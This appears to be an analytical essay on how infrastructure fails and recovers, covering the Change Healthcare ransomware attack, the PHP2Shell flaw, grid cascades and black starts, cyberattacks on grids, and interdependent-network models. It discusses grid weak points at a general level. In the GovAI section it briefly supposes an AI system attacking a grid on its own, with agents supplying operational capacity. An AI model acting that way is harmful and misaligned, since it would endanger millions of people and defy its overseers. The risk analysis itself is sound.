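American doctors and pharmacies usually bill insurers through a clearing house, a company that checks each claim and passes it on. One clearing house, Change Healthcare, handled about half of all US medical claims, according to an estimate from the Justice Department's unsuccessful 2022 lawsuit to stop the insurer UnitedHealth from buying it. Many patients had never heard of Change because it worked behind their pharmacy's or hospital's own software.

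Criminals entered Change's systems in February 2024 through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they locked the company's files. UnitedHealth disconnected Change from its customers to keep the attack from spreading, and paid a ransom of $22 million. The disconnection probably protected the customers, but it also cut off their income.

Medical care continued, with delays. In an American Hospital Association survey, 94 per cent of hospitals reported financial harm and 74 per cent said the attack had directly affected patient care, for example by delaying insurers' approval of treatment. Pharmacists who could not check a patient's insurance asked for cash or handed over the medicine and hoped to be paid later. Hospitals submitted claims on paper or moved to rival clearing houses. But switching could take weeks, because it required new connections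 to every insurer, and some contracts tied customers to Change.

Loans and advance payments covered much of the shortfall. UnitedHealth lent doctors and hospitals about $9 billion without interest, and the government's Medicare programme paid more than $3 billion in advance. Change restored its main pharmacy and payment services in March, but its clearing house did not return to full service until November. Johansmeyer's estimate of the loss, about $2 billion, looks too low because UnitedHealth alone reported costs of about $3.1 billion for 2024.

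Change Healthcare was a single point of failure for some clinics but not for the country as a whole. Those clinics had no other way to bill and nearly closed. Nationally, rivals could take over its work and lenders could cover late insurance payments, but a loan would not help a town without water.

### PHP2Shell, the flaw that did not spread

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers announced two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. Judged only by the number of exposed machines, this was one of the greatest opportunities attackers have ever had.

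*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. Work on a repair stalled repeatedly because every proposed fix risked breaking other software, nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy. AI companies reviewed the code again in August 2026, and Calif, the firm behind the WeChat worm, used AI to help build working attacks.

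The maintainers published their fixes on 21 October, but word had already leaked. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, cites an Amazon report that somebody tried the attack on one of the company's decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, the internet company Cloudflare counted hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours of the announcement and millions by the next day.

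Very few of them seem to have succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successful break-ins up to 26 October, all on decoys that a researcher had made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an intrusion at a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim. In November another firm, Dream, described what appeared to be an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, some of them in a network affiliated with the US government. Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

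Concentration can help defenders, because a large hosting company can protect many customers at once. DreamHost, for example, quickly updated its entire network. But patching probably wasn't the main thing that limited the damage. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and there is no sign that attackers took over large numbers of the unpatched ones. The PHP2Shell fix was also incomplete, and PHP's maintainers had to correct it in November, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

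An earlier flaw in WordPress, the most popular program for building websites, makes a useful comparison. When its developers disclosed that flaw, 25 per cent of organisations using WordPress had a vulnerable server exposed to the internet, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*. A day later the figure was 10 per cent. If it stood for individual machines, that would be a patching rate *p* of

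ln(25 / 10) ≈ 0.92 per day

At that rate, an attacker who broke into 5 per cent of the exposed machines a day would end up with about 5 per cent of them in total. Several groups of attackers exploited the flaw anyway, because researchers soon published attack code that worked on any target. Wiz found no such published code for PHP2Shell.

Luck therefore probably mattered more than the patch. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist whose explanation Tsai summarises, says the attack has to reach the same "slot" on a server repeatedly. On a busy website, other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Thomas Caspers of BSI, the German cyber agency, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

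That luck may not last. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has built a version that works on ordinary servers under load, and has kept it private. So skilled people could overcome the obstacle, and some of the first to do so were defenders, but AI makes that skill easier to acquire. If a similar flaw had been easier to exploit, a four-day head start could have been disastrous for many websites, although taking over a web server is still far from shutting off a city's water.

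PHP2Shell interrupted services mostly because their owners shut them down. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, and Constantin reports that Japanese banks and airlines also took some services offline. A credible threat to shared software can therefore stop services before any attack succeeds.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had technology failures within a week in November. Microsoft had an outage that lasted almost 24 hours, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had one too. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November. The bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble in the following days. Americans filed 6.4 million complaints that week with Downdetector, a website that tracks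 outages, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026).

The causes known so far give little support to the claim by some officials, bank executives and Senator Mark Warner that hurried security updates were to blame. If they were right, AI had disrupted half a dozen major services by finding flaws, without attacking any of them. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) reviewed nine incidents and found no report of an attack in any of them. Only the NSA incident, in which an update meant to fix the PHP flaws slowed the agency's classified network, was explicitly linked to security patching.

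The FAA's leading explanation was that a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, had set off a flood of connection attempts. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its own equipment. Microsoft gave customers a detailed preliminary report, which Hochstein declined to summarise before the final version. At Workday, which runs payroll for many employers, an emergency backup site had unexpectedly written data into the live system.

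Officials had no evidence that the failures were connected, and Downdetector's head of research told Gioino that the timing was "a bit of a coincidence". Unless the final reports show a link, the November failures are best treated as separate accidents. They still show how much disruption one router or bug at a large supplier can cause, and how quickly such suppliers usually recover when nobody is attacking them.

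### When infrastructure depends on AI

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications. AI in turn needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telephone lines. A failure in either AI or these services could therefore weaken the other. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have.

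The danger of this loop varies from plant to plant. Data centres have backup generators, and a control program that runs on a computer inside the power station does not need a distant data centre. The risk is greatest where operators rely on a remote AI model during an emergency. Anthropic's Claude models had errors on 13 November, the same day as the FAA's failure. The errors did no known harm to any utility, but a repair crew that needed one of these models to diagnose a fault would have had to wait. Utilities that relied on the same model would also share its flaws, and one breach of the supplier could reach all of them.

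Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse a mistake. This seems the more serious of their two worries, because people did much of the repair by hand in the earlier cases. Engineers restored Amazon's directory entry, technicians fixed crashed computers one by one after the CrowdStrike update, and Maersk's staff used paper records to keep cargo moving. An employer that has automated such jobs may have no one left who knows how to do them.

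AI could also speed up recovery, as it did at Hugging Face, where the defenders ended up relying on a model they could run on their own machines. A utility can prepare by keeping a model on site and regularly practising without AI. The Carnegie paper urges infrastructure operators to adopt safeguards now, before AI is so deeply built in that changing course becomes too expensive.

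## How a power grid fails and is restarted

Ukraine's electricity stayed on during the NotPetya attack, so people could start rebuilding their computers immediately. A long blackout would prevent that, and most scenarios in which a breach ruins a country involve the power grid. An attacker may be able to black out a country by disrupting only a small part of its grid, because the grid's own safety equipment can shut down the rest. Stopping engineers from restoring power is much harder.

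### Supply and demand, second by second

A grid stores very little electricity. Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis (2018), in *Quantifying Improbability*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explain that supply must equal demand at all times across an *interconnection*, a network whose generators all run in step. In most of Europe the current alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz), and in North America 60 times. If a power station drops out, the remaining generators cover the gap for a moment with the energy of their own rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

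f₀ × m / (2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, *m* is the missing share of supply, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could carry the full load. Suppose a 50-hertz grid with an *H* of 5 seconds loses a tenth of its supply. The frequency then falls by

50 × 0.1 / (2 × 5) = 0.5 hertz per second

European grids begin cutting off customers automatically when their frequency falls to 49 hertz. Unless reserves responded first, this grid would reach that level in two seconds, faster than any human operator can act.

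### The N-1 rule, and how a cascade gets past it

Operators prepare for sudden losses with the *N-1 rule*, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW), supply a city. If each carries 60 MW and one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and the city keeps power. If each carries 80 MW and one fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each. Protective switches then disconnect them before they overheat, and the city loses power.

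A larger grid can fail in the same way, one step at a time. A line or generator trips, and its load shifts to others. Some of these exceed their limits and are disconnected by their own protection, which shifts more load onto the rest. Eventually the grid splits into separate islands. An island with enough generation may survive, and the others lose power. In August 2003, such a cascade cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began when power lines in Ohio, carrying less than their rated load, touched trees that had grown too tall. A software fault had disabled the local control room's alarms.

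The N-1 rule explains why nobody in Britain lost power when hackers shut down a power plant for four days in July 2026. The Brussels Times' *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* (2026) describes the plant as relatively small, and the rule requires a grid to withstand the sudden loss of a much larger one. The rule gives much less protection against an attacker who can remove many elements at once, because operators cannot prepare for every combination. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single losses but about 50 million possible pairs.

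The protective switches cut off power to prevent damage to the equipment. An attacker who only sets off a cascade therefore leaves engineers with a grid that has no power but whose equipment still works.

### Starting from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate anything. After a total blackout, engineers therefore carry out a black start, beginning with the few stations that can start without outside power. These are often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. Engineers use the first station to energise a line to the next one, and connect customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply. When several separate sections of the grid, called islands, are running, engineers match their frequency and voltage and join them.

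An island can collapse again if engineers add too much load at once. Delay also makes restarting harder, because the batteries that run substation switches and communications last only hours. But if the equipment is intact and a neighbouring grid can help, a country can restart its grid within a day.

If large transformers were destroyed, restoring power would take months or years instead of hours. These transformers raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it near the customers. Manufacturers build them to order, a single one can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and delivery can take two years or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* notes that a US law required the Department of Energy to assess whether to stockpile them. In 2023 government auditors found that the department had not set actionable objectives or a timetable for the work.

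Analysts disagree about how few transformers an attacker would need to hit to cause widespread outages. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a scenario in which losing just nine is enough. Even then, operators could usually reroute some power and ration the rest, as Ukraine has done under Russian bombardment. A grid short of transformers is more likely to supply people for a few hours a day than to stay entirely dark. No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large grid transformer.

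### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Digital Substation reports that the Spanish grid met the N-1 rule in all of the operators' calculations on the morning of 28 April 2025. At 12:33 p.m., mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts spent almost a year investigating the causes and presented its conclusions in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

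The trouble began with voltage, roughly the electrical pressure on a line. High-voltage lines push the voltage up when they carry little power. Power stations and devices called shunt reactors hold it down by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work.

The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Around noon the flow of power began to swing back and forth, and Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to calm it. The procedure worked, but it left some lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors during the swings, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the rest of the sequence took half a minute.

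| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberian generators fell out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

The generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for those that remained. Spain allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before protection systems had to act. Many plants also had protection settings that violated the rules or did not suit the grid. Automatic controls began disconnecting customers as the frequency fell, but this could not correct the high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load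 on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That is fair to the technology, but the way Spain ran it contributed to the blackout, because many wind and solar plants operated in a fixed mode that did not respond to voltage. Some conventional power stations that were supposed to help control voltage also fell short of the requirements, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this.

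Engineers restored power in separate islands around stations capable of a black start, and Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first attempts failed. Connections to France and Morocco helped. Restoring the transmission grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*. The rest of Europe's grid operated normally, apart from a brief disturbance in a corner of France.

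The first three losses in the table add up to about 2,000 MW, less than a tenth of what Spain was using at the time. An attacker who controlled that much generation could have started the same cascade, but only when the grid was already weak. The operators did not realise how weak it was. The resulting blackout would have lasted less than a day, because the cascade left the equipment largely undamaged.

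### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to a much worse blackout during a severe cold spell in February 2021. Most of the state has its own interconnection, run by the operator ERCOT, with only limited links to neighbouring grids. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of action, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report led by the federal energy regulator, FERC. That was nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had ever met.

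Weather directly caused just over half of the lost capacity at the worst point, and fuel shortages caused another 12 per cent, according to T&D World. About 2 per cent of the lost capacity had disconnected because the grid's frequency was falling, which is how a cascade starts. In the early hours of 15 February, the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more generators could have disconnected to avoid damage, which would probably have shut down the whole grid.

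ERCOT prevented this by ordering power companies to cut off customers, in cuts that eventually reached 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The cuts were meant to rotate between districts, but they were so large that many places stayed dark. Together, the cuts in Texas and its neighbours were the largest deliberate power cut in US history, and FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) ranks the event third among all US blackouts by the amount of power lost, after those of August 2003 and August 1996.

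The cold that damaged Texas's power supply also disabled several of the stations kept for a black start. A restart would have begun with fewer of these stations and little outside help. Mondaq reports that investigators called for more research into whether such stations would be available in freezing weather, and into further links with neighbouring grids.

### Why very large blackouts are not freaks

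Blackouts have a heavy-tailed distribution. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) studied 15 years of North American records and found that large blackouts were much more common than they would be if failures were independent. In 2009 the statisticians Clauset, Shalizi and Newman analysed 211 American blackouts and estimated that, above a few hundred thousand customers, the chance of exceeding a size *x* falls roughly as

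x^(−1.3)

A blackout ten times as large is then only about 20 times as rare. Cascades are a natural explanation, since each failure makes the next more likely. As a further reason, Carreras and colleagues suggest that growing demand and pressure to save money push grids towards their limits until a blackout forces improvements, so a grid never stays very safe for long.

The formula must stop applying above some size, because a cascade cannot spread beyond the grid. It also covers only how many customers lose power, not how long they go without it. So the research makes a huge accidental blackout plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that a long one could happen.

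### Cyberattacks that cut the power

Hackers have caused very few blackouts, all of them short. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The outage lasted up to six hours, according to Allianz Commercial. They also wiped computers and jammed telephone lines to slow the recovery. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand.

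A more automated attack in December 2016 blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Dragos, an industrial security firm, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that restoring the power might cause lasting damage and prolong the outage. That part of the attack failed.

Alvaro Cardenas, whose team has studied malware used against Ukraine's grid, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that attacks had so far caused local blackouts but no system-wide collapse. Cardenas expects a collapse to leave a whole country without power for several days. Spain's recovery in 16 hours suggests this estimate is pessimistic when the equipment survives and the attacker leaves, though it could be about right if the attacker stays.

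The United States seems to have carried out the most recent attack. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* says that US Cyber Command reportedly switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 to support the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. Commentary from Georgia Tech attributes the blackout in Caracas to manipulation of the grid's control systems rather than to bombed towers or severed lines. If these accounts are right, a leading state can black out part of a capital at a time it chooses, though this operation was meant to be brief.

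CSIS adds that China has gained access to American energy systems without causing outages. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

### What a $100 billion attack would take

A grid attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage, according to *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 paper by Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI, an AI policy research institute. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

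The study considers two ways attackers could do this, by physically damaging critical equipment or by triggering a cascade and then keeping the grid from recovering. GovAI finds that the main constraint is *operational capacity*, the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. Neither method depends on a single narrow technical step that AI might suddenly make easy.

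The number of targets affects an attack's chance of success. Suppose attackers can try to disable 100 generators and need to disable at least 50. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the attack has about a 3 per cent chance of success. That rises to 54 per cent if each attempt has a 50 per cent chance, and to 98 per cent if each has a 60 per cent chance, so modest improvements by either side can decide the outcome. But if all 100 generators share one flaw, so that the same trick works on all of them or none, a 40 per cent chance per attempt gives the whole attack a 40 per cent chance.

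GovAI says attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear "qualitatively easier" than those causing $100 billion. At the same cost per person, they would need a tenth as much disruption, such as 100 million people without power for 17 hours. A single cascading failure could come close to that, and the attackers would not have to keep disrupting repairs for a week. The accidental blackout of 2003 cost between $4 billion and $10 billion.

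*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a smaller attack that a leading state might want to make, which would cut power to about a million customers and cause billions of dollars in losses without doing enough damage to make retaliation certain. GovAI similarly thinks that the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack but have strong reasons not to do so outside a war. It therefore recommends against tying costly, specialised safeguards to the $100 billion scenario. An AI system that let much less skilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers elsewhere.

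Fear of retaliation would not restrain an AI system acting on its own, a case GovAI's argument about states does not cover. AI agents could also supply operational capacity, since an attacker with enough computing power could assign a team of them to every power station in a region. But a grid attack requires getting into many sites without alerting any of them until the chosen day, and the trial and error that got agents into Hugging Face would give defenders many chances to notice. The shortage of operational capacity that GovAI describes is a real constraint today, but AI could ease it faster than it could ease a shortage of, say, explosives.

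### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes the best-known hypothetical large attack on a power grid. Hackers spend months placing malware in the control rooms of American power stations. They reach more than 100 sites, but protective equipment blocks the attack at 57 per cent of them. On a summer day, the hackers damage 50 generators, and the resulting cascade cuts power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, DC.

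Engineers restore power to half the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks, mainly because companies are afraid to reconnect their remaining generators until they know why the others failed. Spain did not have this delay because nobody had wrecked any generators there. An attacker could plausibly prolong a blackout by leaving companies unsure why their generators failed, without destroying more equipment.

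Lloyd's puts the cost to the US economy at $243 billion over five years. In the most extreme version, the hackers damage 100 generators, full recovery takes about a month and the cost exceeds $1 trillion. The scenario depends on several assumptions that favour the attackers, including that nobody recognises the program during its months in the control rooms and that companies that see odd traffic do not tell one another.

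Lee and colleagues at Johns Hopkins tested the scenario by simulating attacks on the region's actual mix of power stations. To trigger the cascade, the attackers had to remove about 18,000 MW, or a tenth of the region's capacity. In the simulations, the attack Lloyd's described was possible but improbable. It became considerably more likely when they dropped some arbitrary restrictions or made the attackers slightly more skilled. Small improvements in defence made it considerably less likely. The simulations left out the attackers' risk of being caught, so the probabilities are probably too high.

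Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report* goes further and calls the technical details too flawed to use. It describes the scenario as a known weakness in generators combined with a repeat of the 2003 blackout. This criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact sequence of events, but it matters less for the costs, which depend on how many people lose power and for how long.

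### Counting in person-days

Person-days put these events on one scale. GovAI's threshold comes to

100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

which works out at about $143 of damage per person-day. Lloyd's has a middle version of its scenario in which the average person in the region loses power for 8.1 days, or about 750 million person-days in all. It puts the direct loss of business revenue at $130 billion, or $173 per person-day. The two studies therefore roughly agree about direct damage. The much larger total of $544 billion that Lloyd's gives for this version also includes five years of wider economic losses.

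India's blackouts of July 2012 are the largest on record by number of people affected. At 2:33 a.m. on 30 July, during hot weather and high demand, an overloaded line tripped and the northern grid collapsed. About 300 million people lived in the area, and full restoration took until 4 p.m. At 1 p.m. the next day, a similar failure took down three regional grids, with about 620 million inhabitants, for eight and a half hours. The restart had restored power but had not fixed the weakness that caused the first collapse. An attacker who still had access could similarly bring down a grid again after it was restored.

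The figures for real events in this table are upper limits, because they assume that everyone waited until the end.

| Event or scenario | People affected | Time without power | Person-days | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | 6 hours | 56,000 | 0.008% |
| Texas, 2021 | 4.5 million | 4 days | 18 million | 3% |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million | 16 and 12 hours | 35 million | 5% |
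| India, 2012 | 300 million, then 620 million | 13.5 hours, then 8.5 hours | 390 million | 55% |
| Lloyd’s, mildest version | 93 million | 3.8 days on average | 350 million | 50% |
| GovAI's threshold | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million | 100% |

The Ukrainian figure counts customers, and a customer is often a whole household. Counting people might double or triple the figure, but the threshold would still be several thousand times as large. If the attack in Venezuela had cut off power to all of Caracas, a city of about three million, for six hours, the total would be 750,000 person-days, and the threshold would be about 900 times as large. Reports do not establish that the outage was anywhere near that size.

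India's total is much too high, because nearly half of the people in the affected area already had no electricity and many others got their power back early. A more realistic figure is 100 million to 200 million person-days. That is still thousands of times the Ukrainian figure, and India's government and economy carried on. Many Indian businesses and better-off households were used to power cuts and had their own generators or batteries, an advantage that most Europeans and Americans lack.

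The Indian blackout is nevertheless weak evidence about a week-long one. Counting person-days gives the first hour without power the same weight as the hundredth, although a family can easily manage without a refrigerator or a water pump for an evening. If, for illustration, the harm to each person grew with the square of the time without power, even the undiscounted Indian figure would fall from 55 per cent of GovAI's threshold to under 4 per cent.

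The measure also doesn't account for the weather or the state of the equipment. Texas has about half as many person-days in the table as Spain and Portugal, but the state officially counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from cold. The Iberian blackout came on a mild spring day. And 700 million person-days could also mean 3.3 million people, roughly the population of Puerto Rico, without power for 212 days. Some people there waited even longer after Hurricane Maria in 2017.

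## How failure passes from one sector to another

Much of the harm in a long power cut comes from losing other services that need electricity. Water pumps stop, phone masts run down their batteries and shops cannot take cards. This spread between sectors is the third link in the chain. Researchers who counted real incidents found that it usually stops after a step or two, although physicists have built models in which the whole system collapses.

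### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the best-known model of how failure spreads between networks. One example is a power network coupled to a communications network. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer gets its electricity from the same station. Within each network, the nodes (stations or computers) are also linked to one another at random.

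A node fails if its partner in the other network fails. It also fails if it loses its connection to the core, the largest connected group in its own network. Now remove some of the power stations at random:

1. The computers that depended on those stations fail.
2. The power network breaks into pieces. Stations outside the core fail, and so do their computers.
3. The communications network has different links, so these losses cut off computers in other places. They fail too, along with their stations.
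4. The new losses break up the power network further, and the failures bounce back and forth until a shared core holds together or nothing is left.

Suppose each node has four links on average, and we remove 45 per cent of the stations. The share of each network still working falls from 55 per cent to 46, then 35, 28, 21, 11 and finally zero. If we remove only 35 per cent, the failures stop spreading with 46 per cent of each network still working.

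The mathematics is short. Let *p* be the share of nodes left after the first removal, *k* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share that finally survives. For a single network,

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

The bracket is the chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the core. In a coupled pair, the node's partner needs such a link as well, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

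Here *p* is the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, and *k* is the average number of links per node. In a single network, a connected core survives as long as *p* is above 1/k, and it shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* approaches that value. A coupled pair needs *p* to be at least about 2.4554/k. At that threshold the core still contains 1.2564/k of the nodes, but if *p* is slightly lower, no core survives. With four links per node, the threshold is 0.25 for a single network and about 0.61 for a coupled pair.

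| | Single network | Coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nodes that must remain | 25% | 61% |
| Random loss that breaks it up | 75% | 39% |
| Core just before the break-up | Close to zero | 31% |

Coupling makes the system fail sooner and much more suddenly.

Even so, one random failure does not bring down a healthy pair of networks in this model. With four links per node, removing one station from a large pair shrinks each core by only about 1.15 nodes on average. A single failure is dangerous only if the system is already on the verge of collapse. With 2.5 links per node, randomly losing just under 2 per cent of nodes would destroy both networks. Carreras and colleagues suggested that pressure to save money pushes power grids towards their limits. If that holds for other sectors, some real systems may be closer to collapse than they look.

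One breach can also disable many nodes. An attacker who exploited a flaw shared by 39 per cent of the nodes could cause the whole initial loss at once, and one who targeted the most important nodes would probably need to disable fewer.

### What the model leaves out

Real infrastructure rarely depends on a single partner. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures*, call one-to-one dependence perhaps too idealistic, and compare it with several alternatives. The differences are large. Suppose 40 per cent of suppliers fail at random. A customer with one supplier has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its service. If it has three suppliers and needs only one of them, its chance rises to

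1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 per cent

but if it needs all three, the chance falls to 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. A hospital that can use either the grid or its own generator is in the second position. A factory that needs power, water and gas is in the third.

Some nodes can also run without the other network, at least for a while. Qian and colleagues cite a finding by Parshani, one of the original model's creators, that weaker coupling between the networks makes the collapse gradual instead of sudden, which would give operators some warning. The original model also leaves out time. In it, a phone mast with an eight-hour battery fails as soon as its power station does, even though engineers might restore the power in six hours.

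The model underestimates failures because it leaves out the overloads that drive a cascade within a grid, and overestimates them because it leaves out the islands that can keep running after a grid splits. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026) warn in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* that the pattern of connections alone can mislead, because failures also depend on how people operate the equipment. Their simulations started from regions of the United States with repeated severe power cuts. In the worst of these scenarios, communications equipment failed at about 2.5 times the rate of the power equipment.

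Tying a power grid more closely to a communications network can make the grid less vulnerable, because operators can use the communications to halt a cascade. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali et al., 2017) found this in all but the most extreme case, using a model of how power actually flows instead of the simple rules. The simple model includes the harm from dependence but none of the benefit that led people to connect the networks.

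The timing of the Italian blackout of September 2003 suggests a cascade within the power grid, although papers in this field often cite it as a real example of failures passing back and forth between power and communications. A Swiss line failed at 3:01 a.m. after electricity arced from it to a tree, a second failed at 3:25, and by 3:27 all of mainland Italy was dark. Computer failures aren't needed to explain this sequence. Communications trouble may have slowed the restart, but power was back across the country within about 18 hours. The Buldyrev model is best treated as proof that mutual dependence can produce sudden collapse, not as an estimate of how close any country is to one.

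### Does the internet have critical hubs?

A related dispute concerns attacks on the best-connected parts of a network. In 2000 the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied networks in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. Random failures barely affect such a network, because they usually hit nodes with few links. But removing a few per cent of the nodes, starting with the biggest hubs, breaks it into fragments. They thought the internet had this structure, and many people concluded that an attacker could bring it down by disabling a few machines.

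Buldyrev and colleagues found that large differences in how many connections nodes have protect a single network from random failure but make a pair of coupled networks more fragile. A well-connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so it fails when that node does.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, answered that the physicists had misunderstood the internet's structure. A router, the machine that directs internet traffic, can handle only so much data, so it can serve either many slow connections or a few fast ones. The routers with the most links therefore tend to be at the edge, connecting homes and offices, while the core consists of fast machines with relatively few links and many alternative routes. Destroying one of these edge routers would cut off its own customers but leave almost everyone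 else online.

Some of the internet's fragility comes from the rules that all its machines follow. Routers generally accept what neighbouring routers announce about where to send traffic, so a false or mistaken announcement can do more damage than a broken machine. In October 2021, for example, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres, and its systems stopped announcing their location to the rest of the internet. The company's services were unavailable for about six hours, although its computers were undamaged.

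The engineers have the stronger argument because they looked at real equipment. Their answer is only partly reassuring, though. Losing a few key machines would not end the internet, but an attacker who could abuse a rule or program that many machines share would not need to target particular machines.

### What thousands of incidents show

*Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) examines 1,749 infrastructure failures in 29 European countries, nearly all from after 2000. The cases come from a database of serious failures reported in the news, which the Dutch research organisation TNO updated daily. The database held more than 2,375 incidents worldwide at the time of this first analysis. Each failure had to be large enough for society to notice, such as a power cut affecting at least 100,000 customers. The researchers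 recorded whether each failure began by itself or followed from a failure elsewhere.

| Position in the cascade | Failures | For each failure one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Began by itself | 1,248 | |
| One step away | 421 | 0.34 |
| Two steps away | 76 | 0.18 |
| Three steps away | 4 | 0.05 |

Nearly 30 per cent of the failures resulted from another failure, so cascades are common. But a cascade keeps growing only if each failure causes more than one other on average. That average, shown in the last column, starts far below one and falls with each step. No cascade in the data went deeper than three steps.

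Energy was the only sector that started more cascades (146) than it suffered (76). An energy failure that spread caused about two others, but many never spread, so energy failures overall caused about one further failure for every two incidents. Telecommunications came next, with about two further failures for every five incidents.

By June 2009 the database had grown to more than 4,500 events. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) again found that fewer sectors drove cascades than many models suggest. News reports hardly ever mentioned two sectors causing failures in each other, which is the central mechanism of the Buldyrev model.

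The same team extended this argument in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011). They found a few one-way paths out of energy and telecommunications, rather than the wide web of unknown dependencies that experts had feared, and most cascades stopped quickly. They argued that this weakened the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure.

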